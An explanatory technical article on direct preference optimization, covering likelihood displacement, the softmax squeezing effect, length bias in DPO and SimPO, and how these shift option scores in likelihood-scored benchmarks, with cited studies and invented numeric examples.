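The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so other outputs must then become more likely. Users may see better answers, worse answers, or the same answers in different words, depending on which outputs gain probability. The answer options in a likelihood-scored benchmark can also gain or lose probability.

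### The loss leaves the destination open

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to the question about Earth's core, and the training pair prefers "Mostly iron" to "Iron, I guess". "Mostly magma" appears in no pair. With $\beta=0.1$, training could end in either of these ways:

| Response | Before training | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly iron (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
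| Iron, I guess (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mostly magma (in no pair) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

In both runs, the preferred response goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, so the loss is 0.616 in both. But after the second run, the model answers "Mostly magma" 78% of the time. If the model could also write "Chiefly iron", that response could have received the 78% instead, with the same loss.

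Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A model that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if the probabilities of all the training responses to a prompt are multiplied by the same factor, as long as their total stays below one. The remaining probability can be distributed among other texts in any way.

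Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that training can also lower the loss without raising the preferred response's probability, just by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs built from different models' responses to the same prompts. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, and so did their combined probability, which means that responses outside the pairs gained probability. The run was extreme, with 100 passes over the data, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

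### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its name. Likelihood displacement occurs if training reduces the preference loss and yet leaves the preferred responses with a lower average log-probability than before:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

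They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse, for example because they mean the opposite. The loss and the log-probability of the preferred response can be the same in both cases, so neither can be used to tell the two apart.

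Their simplest experiment uses prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a given statement, and each answer is a single token. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
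|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

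The largest drops in probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, range from 0.21 to 0.96, though the probability may have partly recovered by the end. The displacement was benign when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, some of the probability went to tokens that mean the opposite of the preferred one. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

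Even the benign rows matter for likelihood scoring. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" after a space are three different tokens, though a user would hardly notice which one the model produced. A program that looks up only the first would record its probability falling from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B.

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues still found it with one prompt and one-token responses, where most of these causes are absent, and got similar results when they skipped the fine-tuning. The effect also persisted when they replaced DPO with IPO, a related preference loss.

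### Why both responses can fall

Let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. One small training step on a pair moves the parameters by $\eta\kappa\,(g_w-g_l)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the gap grows. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities change by

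$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\kappa\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\kappa\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The gap grows by $\eta\kappa\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. The part of the update that lowers the rejected response's probability then also lowers the preferred response's, by more than the other part raises it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a related theorem, in which the similarity of the gradients determines the direction of the changes and the responses' initial probabilities determine their size.

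Razin and colleagues trace the similarity to the vectors inside the model. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ also has a vector $W_z$, its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities. For one-token responses $w$ and $l$, the log-probability gap is therefore $(W_w-W_l)\cdot h$, and training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$. Every other token's score changes in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$, whether or not the token is a sensible answer.

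An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first coordinate measures how strongly a word negates, and the second measures how ordinary it is as a one-word reply. The preferred token "No" is $(3,1)$ and the rejected token "Never" is $(4,0)$, so $h$ moves in the direction $(3,1)-(4,0)=(-1,1)$. The example assumes that $h$ moves half that distance and the token vectors stay fixed.

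| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (3, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

"Never" negates more strongly than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving away from negation in general. The loss on the pair falls because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the model has begun to answer "Yes". In real training the token vectors also change, which helps the preferred token somewhat, and Razin and colleagues' theorem accounts for this.

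For longer responses, the hidden embeddings along the way also matter. Let $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ be the embedding the model produces after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of $y$, and let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these embeddings over all positions of the preferred and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2,\qquad H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\quad H_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,y_{l,<k}}$$

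CHES is the inner product of the rejected and preferred responses' summed embeddings, minus the inner product of the preferred response's sum with itself. It has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with summed embeddings in place of gradients, and a high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. To simplify the problem, the derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each of them freely, considers only the immediate change, and sets a number of coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice.

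The score nevertheless predicted displacement in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained models separately on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, except in the lowest group, where it rose. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the inner product of the final embeddings, didn't predict the drops. The choice of measure matters because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, several papers attribute displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways.

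CHES also depends on response length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a variant that replaces the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ with per-token averages.

### Training on refusals that made a model refuse less

A second experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that displacement can change what a model writes. They tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, they had each model write two responses, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

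On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusals in general.

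Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more of the data was kept. The filter mostly removed pairs whose two responses were of the same type. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further. DPO on a separate set of responses with human labels caused no displacement.

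In these experiments, the preferred response often remained more probable than the rejected one. A model that had started to comply with unsafe requests could therefore have passed a likelihood test that compared only those two responses. It is less clear how often something similar happens in ordinary preference training. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction following and benchmark performance, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. They don't claim that catastrophic cases are universal.

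### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found another reason why probability can move to texts outside the pair. It comes from the softmax function. Suppose training only pushes down the log-probability of one token, $l$, and can adjust the scores directly. A step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta s_l=-\eta(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta s_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

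Each of the other scores rises in proportion to the probability the token already has. The most likely token gets the largest boost, while an unlikely token gets almost none and loses ground when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With four possible first words for the answer about Earth's core and $\eta=1$, the result depends heavily on which word training pushes down:

| First word | Before | After pushing down "Quartz" | After pushing down "The" |
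|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| It | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| Iron | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Quartz | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down "Quartz" lowers its probability by only 0.008, while "The" gains 0.103, mostly at the expense of "It" and "Iron". The right answer, "Iron", loses more probability than "Quartz", the wrong answer that training was meant to suppress. Pushing down "The", a likely word, instead raises the probability of all three other words.

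Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the pushed-down token always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. The remaining tokens tend to lose more probability when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the pushed-down token is very unlikely. Both conditions are common when the training pairs come from people or other models, because the trained model may assign low probability even to good responses from these sources. Responses sampled from the model itself are more probable under it, which may be one reason such pairs often work better.

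DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which complicates this account. If training adjusts the scores directly and both responses continue the same text, this push and the downward push on the rejected response cancel for every token except the preferred and rejected ones. Once the responses diverge, the pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel this way. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real training, so the four-word example is a sketch of the mechanism and can't predict the size of the changes.

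Their experiments show the predicted pattern. They trained models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and of ChatGPT rephrasings of both that were not in the training data. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. Those of the rephrased preferred responses fell faster than those of the original preferred responses, but more slowly than those of the rephrased rejected responses.

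To find the missing probability, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. Over eight passes through the data, this sum rose from −113 to −63 nats, which shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated on its most likely tokens. The sum isn't the log-probability of any response the model would write, because each token is predicted from the preferred response's text and not the model's own.

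If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. The researchers therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. During DPO, the other responses then lost probability more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model trained with the standard procedure before DPO, and 69% after four passes of DPO.

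### Responses outside the training data

Displacement also appears on prompts the model was not trained on. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on the test split of UltraFeedback. The average log-probability fell for both the preferred and the rejected responses, although some individual responses became more likely. The paper attributes the fall to pairs in which the two responses are similar. Some UltraFeedback pairs contain nearly or exactly identical responses, including one in which both are "Female."

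They also computed $g_w\cdot g_l$ for the test pairs, using the model before DPO, and found it positive in 71.4% of them. In those pairs, lowering the rejected response's probability also pulls down the preferred one's. The preferred response's probability falls only if this pull outweighs $\|g_w\|^2$. Their method weakens the pull by multiplying the rejected response's term in the loss by a number below one. The preferred responses then keep more of their probability, but the gap between the two responses grows less.

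Kim and colleagues offer a different condition for when a response gains probability in one DPO step. They compare the share of its comparisons that the response won in the data with the share the current model implies. The implied chance of beating a rival $\tilde y$ is

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_y-\Delta_{\tilde y}]\big)$$

where $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_{\tilde y}$ are the two responses' log-probabilities under the current model minus those under the reference model. The model's implied share is the average of this chance over the response's rivals. If a response won three of its four comparisons and the model implies a share of 0.6, its probability rises. If the model already implies 0.8, it falls. Responses that appear in no comparison stay where they are.

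Under this condition, a preferred response that appears in only one pair should always gain probability, because it has won all its comparisons and the implied share is always below one. This happened when Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, but when they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses lost probability. The condition treats each response separately, but in a real model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others with related meanings. Even in the single-pair experiment, a response similar to the preferred one gained noticeably, although it was not in the data.

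### What this means for exam options

An exam option normally appears in no training pair, so its probability changes only through these side effects. For an option $o$ after an exam question $q$, the first-order formula becomes

$$\Delta\log\pi(o\mid q)\approx\eta\sum_i\kappa_i\;g_{o\mid q}\cdot\left(g_{w,i}-g_{l,i}\right)$$

where $i$ runs over the training pairs. Nothing in the formula determines whether the sum is positive or negative, or makes it equal for all four options.

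The experiments establish displacement for training responses, rephrasings of them, and held-out responses from the same source. Extending this result to exam options assumes that the same side effects occur with a different kind of prompt, often plain text with several solved examples, followed by a word or a letter instead of a full response. Some carry-over is plausible because the same parameters produce all of these probabilities. But the held-out UltraFeedback responses resemble the training responses far more than "iron" after "Answer:" does, so their average drop is not an estimate of how that word's probability changes.

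If all options do fall by the same number of nats, only normalized accuracy can change, as the previous section explained. But under either rule, the score then reflects a smaller share of the model's outputs. In the first example about Earth's core, 28.3% of the model's outputs began with one of the four options. If all four options lost 3 nats, only 1.4% would.

If the options fall by different amounts, their order can change, and the two mechanisms differ in how easily they could cause this. Shifts in the hidden embedding can reverse an order, as when "Yes" overtook "No". Squeezing at a single position can't reverse the order of two tokens unless one of them is the token being pushed down, because the likelier token always receives the larger boost. With letter options, squeezing alone would make the model more confident in the letter it already favoured, right or wrong, and leave accuracy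 unchanged. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a compatible pattern, in which texts that were already improbable lose disproportionately. Squeezing can still reorder options of several tokens, because each option's total adds up changes from several positions.

The closest evidence from actual exams concerns the answer letters on multiple-choice questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained with DPO and one trained with RLHF on questions from MMLU and two other exams. Calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence in its chosen letter and how often that letter is right, ranged from 14.2 to 20.1 percentage points. They report that models tended to put most of their confidence in one letter whether or not it was correct. This fits the squeezing effect but doesn't test it. Xiao and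 colleagues propose a different explanation, that the model learns to favour preferred responses more strongly than human annotators do, and that this carries over to exam letters.

Their measure also can't detect when all four letters lose probability by the same proportion, because it divides each letter's probability by the total for A to D. A model that gives the letters 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 has the same measured confidence as one that gives them 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, although the second model begins nine out of ten answers with something other than one of these letters.

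## How preference optimization changes the probability of short and long answers

Preference optimization could plausibly change the probabilities of short and long exam options by different amounts. Annotators often prefer the longer of two responses, and the DPO loss sums changes in log-probability over every token of a response. But an exam option is only a few words long and usually isn't a complete response, so training that favors long responses need not favor long options.

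### Longer responses often win

Many preference datasets favour longer responses, though by very different amounts. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the responses people preferred were on average 5% longer than those they rejected in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries.

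In response pairs made by a strong and a weak model, the preferred response can be longer much more often. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs from Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute also used for Olmo 3. The preferred response was longer in 81% of them, with a median difference of 524 characters. The share was 87% for a pair of Gemma 2 models, but only 44% and 48% for two pairs of OLMo 2 models.

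*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measures annotators' preference for longer responses in MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Some of those wins were surely deserved, since a longer answer can be better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to distinguish a bias shared by all annotators from a real difference in quality using the judgments alone.

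### Sums in DPO, averages in SimPO

The DPO loss compares log-ratios, the log-probability of a response under the current model minus that under the reference model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) writes each log-ratio as a sum over tokens and points out that a much longer preferred response can build up a large lead through the number of its tokens. SimPO divides by that number. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set the two gradients side by side:

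$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[d_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[s_\theta\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The weights $d_\theta$ and $s_\theta$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink as the model learns to favor the chosen response over the rejected one. Under DPO, a 400-token response contributes 400 token gradients, and a 100-token response contributes 100. The longer response's total gradient is four times as large if the token gradients all point the same way, and about twice as large if they are unrelated. SimPO removes this advantage by dividing by $|y|$.

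Suppose a preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05 nats. The preferred response gains 15 nats and the rejected one 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the model has learned nothing about what makes one response better. The SimPO loss stays the same because both averages rise by 0.05. So if preferred responses tend to be longer, DPO rewards a general increase in log-probability per token, which is nearly the per-byte shift that favours longer options under acc. If rejected responses tend to be longer, DPO rewards a general drop per token. This calculation gives only the direction of one influence on training, and log-probabilities often fell during DPO in the displacement experiments.

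Meng and colleagues tested length normalization by training with SimPO and with a version that used the total log-probability instead of the average. They report that normalization shortened responses by up to 25% in most cases, but their table of average lengths shows reductions of 18 to 21% in three of four comparisons and an increase of 6% in the fourth. The 25% figure may come from two of those three comparisons, in which responses without normalization were about 25% longer than those with it. Because the test compared two versions of SimPO, it doesn't show that SimPO writes shorter responses than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark of 805 prompts, SimPO's responses were up to 26% longer than DPO's.

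They also added length normalization to DPO itself. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 21.0% when the training pairs had a strong length bias, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% when preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths. This suggests that summing over tokens does the most harm when the training data have a strong length bias. Some developers now normalize routinely. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, used the length-normalized DPO loss for all the datasets it compared.

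### How much longer the written responses become

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the HH dialogues and the Reddit summaries. After DPO, its answers were on average twice as long as those in the training data, far more than the 5 to 8% difference in length between preferred and rejected responses would suggest. In one run on HH, the answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

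Their remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward the model is meant to maximize. This adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the DPO gap in the loss, so length accounts for part of a longer response's win. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair starts training with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Some runs with the penalty and a small $\beta$ wrote answers as short as runs with $\beta=0.5$, but had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on the summaries. Much of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for quality.

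Ferrara and colleagues instead added a bias parameter to the DPO loss to absorb the annotators' preference for long responses. This removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. R-DPO removed 77 to 89%, but the trained model predicted the annotators' choices worse on pairs of unequal length than on other pairs. They interpret this as an over-correction towards short responses. In the same dataset, annotators favoured responses with Markdown formatting almost exactly as strongly as longer ones, yet DPO barely changed how often the model used Markdown. This is consistent with the DPO loss amplifying length in particular, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

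DPO doesn't always lengthen responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found shorter ones on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, for both of its starting models. The lengths in this table are comparable only within a row:

| Study | Starting model | Average length before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 289 | 385 |
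| Ferrara and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 310 | 378 |
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 914 | 1,477 |
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 1,082 | 1,585 |
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Arena-Hard | supervised fine-tuned model | 1,254 | 921 |
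| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Arena-Hard | instruction-tuned model | 580 | 533 |

Response length grew most, in relative terms, in models that initially wrote short responses, while models that already wrote long ones hardly changed or became briefer. Researchers comparing benchmark scores therefore can't assume, without checking, that a preference-optimized model has become wordier.

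### What a reward for length does to a complete response

In the ideal solution of the DPO problem, the log-probability of a response differs from its reference value by $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$. Suppose that the reward consists of a quality score $q$ and a bonus of $\lambda$ for each of the response's $n$ tokens. The shift is then

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}+\frac{\lambda n}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If the two are equally good, the log-probability of the longer one rises relative to the shorter one by $\lambda/\beta$ nats for each extra token. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, a 12-token response gains 1.2 nats from its length and a 4-token response gains 0.4. The difference of 0.8 nats makes the ratio of the longer response's probability to the shorter one's 2.2 times what it was in the reference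 model.

These values are realistic in size. If the longer response in the unequal MultiPref pairs typically had 100 extra tokens, and length alone explained its advantage, $\lambda$ would be about 0.01. Park and colleagues derived the same formula with the opposite sign for R-DPO, which penalizes length by $\alpha$ per token. They used $\alpha=0.01$ on HH and included 0.1 among their values of $\beta$.

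A bonus of 0.1 nats per token would have a modest effect on exam options. At four bytes per token, it is 0.025 nats per byte, a tenth of the shift in the earlier example about Earth's interior. Under acc, it would change the answer only on close questions. For example, a correct option eight tokens longer than its rival would overtake it only if it had trailed by less than 0.8 nats. Between complete responses that differ by 100 tokens, the same bonus would amount to 10 nats, a factor of 22,000 in their relative probability.

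### An exam option is only an opening

The formula above applies to complete responses, including the end token, whereas the harness scores an option as the opening of a response. To find how the probability of an opening shifts, one has to add up the ideal probabilities of all responses that begin with option $o$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove the general result, which in this notation reads

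$$\pi^*(o\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,o)}\Big[e^{r(x,\,oz)/\beta}\Big]$$

where $z$ is whatever the reference model writes after the option. Since $Z(x)$ is the same average taken over all the reference model's responses, an option gains probability exactly when the responses that begin with it have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than responses in general. The option's own length doesn't appear. If responses that begin with a 4-token option and with a 12-token option all end up 60 tokens long and equally good, both options shift by the same amount.

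A preference for long responses can even favour the shorter option. Suppose that the reward is only the length bonus, again with $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, and that the reference model continues two options differently. The shifts below leave out $-\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both:

| Option | What the reference model does after it | Shift with the end token counted | Shift as an opening |
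|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | stops 90% of the time; otherwise continues to 60 tokens in all | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 12 tokens | always stops | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The longer option's log-probability rises by 0.8 nats relative to the shorter one's when each is scored as a complete response, but falls by 2.5 nats when each is scored as an opening. The 60-token responses have such a large effect because the formula averages $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than the reward itself. Each has a weight of $e^6\approx403$, compared with $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$ for stopping after four tokens. In the ideal model, 97% of the responses that begin with the short option would continue past it.

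*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible result by following the model token by token. In the ideal model, each token's log-ratio times $\beta$ equals that token's reward plus the change in value, where value measures the reward still to come. When the whole reward arrives with the end token, as in standard RLHF, summing over an option's tokens cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the value after the option minus the value before it, whether the option has 4 tokens or 12.

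So an ideal model has no preference for long options as such. An option's length can directly affect its score only if the evaluator counts the end token or the model generalizes imperfectly from its training pairs.

### Evidence of imperfect generalization

Real DPO training may, as a side effect, produce the general gain per token described above, which would also apply to exam options, whether or not they are complete responses.

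Meng and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability per token. It was 0.34 after SimPO, which they describe as similar to the supervised model's, 0.59 after DPO, and 0.82 after SimPO without length normalization. Average log-probability per token is similar to acc_norm, so DPO strengthened the tendency of longer responses to score higher on that kind of measure. But a rank correlation doesn't give the size of the effect in nats, and these were complete chat responses rather than benchmark answers.

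DPO treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio as a response's reward. Park and colleagues found that this reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but that length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers the trained model wrote itself. They conclude that the length bias appears when the model moves outside its training data. However, some correlation would arise on the model's own answers even without a bias. When a model writes a response, the expected log-ratio of its next token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a reward for length than it appears from the percentages.

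### The shift at the opening

Preference optimization can also teach a model to open with a full sentence, which lowers the probability of every bare answer. Even a mild preference for full sentences could have a large effect. Suppose the reward is 0.4 lower for responses that open with a bare answer than for those that open with a full sentence, so annotators choose the full sentence 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal model reduces the odds of a bare opening by a factor of $e^4\approx55$. In the first example about Earth's core, the share of outputs that begin with a listed option would fall from 28.3% to 0.7%, and the log-probability of each option would fall by 3.7 nats.

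A loss of this size shared by every option does not change acc, but under acc_norm it would be enough to switch the choice in the earlier question about Earth's atmosphere to the longer option. A gain per token favours longer options under acc, so both scores could shift towards longer options for different reasons.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that DPO changes the beginning of responses most. It compared a Llama 3 model after several rounds of DPO with its supervised predecessor on 1,000 instructions. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions was high for the first tokens and much lower later in the response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar concentration at the start of responses, with a smaller rise near the end, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The pattern may be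 common to several kinds of post-training.

Qi and colleagues also trained models on shortened responses. Training on only the first half of each response gave a length-adjusted win rate of 25.2%, compared with 24.9% for full responses and 21.5% before DPO. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than before DPO. So the useful signal was in the first half of the responses, but the first quarter alone wasn't enough.

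A KL divergence doesn't show which answers gained or lost probability, so these measurements don't establish that bare answers became less probable. The measurements also didn't use exam prompts with solved examples, which encourage a bare answer and might limit any loss. Any loss is also unlikely to be equal for all options. "Nitrogen" can begin a full sentence, as in "Nitrogen makes up 78% of the atmosphere", so it keeps some of the probability that full sentences gain. HellaSwag's options are already sentences or long phrases and may lose little. If the options that read most like ordinary prose are also the longest, they become more probable relative to the others, even under acc.

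Changes in formatting could take probability from bare answers in the same way. When Ferrara and colleagues used R-DPO at its published strength of $\alpha=0.02$, the small model's responses shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose to 70%, from 58% in the reference model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this pattern, in which correcting one bias redirects training pressure towards another. Even if a developer controls response length, training may shift probability at the start of a response from a bare answer such as "iron" to a heading.

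The links between preference data and exam scores thus rest on different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Longer responses win more often | measured in several datasets, with exceptions |
| A general gain per token lowers the DPO loss when preferred responses are longer | derived from the loss |
| DPO makes written responses longer | measured, with exceptions |
| A complete response of $n$ tokens shifts by $\lambda n/\beta$, apart from quality and a constant | derived for an ideal model and an assumed reward |
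| An option's shift depends on the texts that continue it | derived for an ideal model |
| DPO strengthens the link between length and average log-probability | measured on held-out chat responses |
| DPO changes the first tokens most | measured on chat prompts |
| All bare answers lose a similar number of nats | assumed, with no direct measurement |

None of these studies tracked the log-probabilities of short and long exam options through preference training, so the size and even the direction of the length effect on an actual benchmark remain to be measured.

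## When option scores agree with the answers a model writes

Likelihood scoring would be a less laborious substitute for reading a model's answers if the highest-scoring option were always the answer the model writes most often. Let $p_i$ be the probability of option $i$ as worded, and let $G_i$ be the set of all outputs that give option $i$ as the answer, in any wording. For "iron", this set also contains "Mostly iron" and "Earth's core is an iron alloy". The score and the written answers agree on a question when the option with the highest $p_i$ also has the highest $P(G_i)$.

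Option scores are likely to agree with the model's written answers when the listed wordings cover most of its outputs, each meaning has one main wording, the evaluator's prompt and chat template match the ones in use, and the model answers without reasoning first. Preference optimization can undermine these conditions without changing the model's knowledge, for example by training it to open with full sentences or to give an explanation before the answer.

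### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose the model's outputs on the question about Earth's core divide up like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Output begins with | Answer it gives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| iron | iron | 0.20 |
| Mostly iron | iron | 0.22 |
| magma | magma | 0.06 |
| Molten rock | magma | 0.48 |
| anything else | another answer or none | 0.04 |

The benchmark marks the model right because "iron" is more than three times as probable as "magma". But 54% of the outputs give magma as the answer and only 42% give iron. Low coverage made this disagreement possible, and it happened because most of the unlisted wordings mean magma. If "Mostly iron" had a probability of 0.54 and "Molten rock" 0.16, the score and the written answers would agree, with the same coverage.

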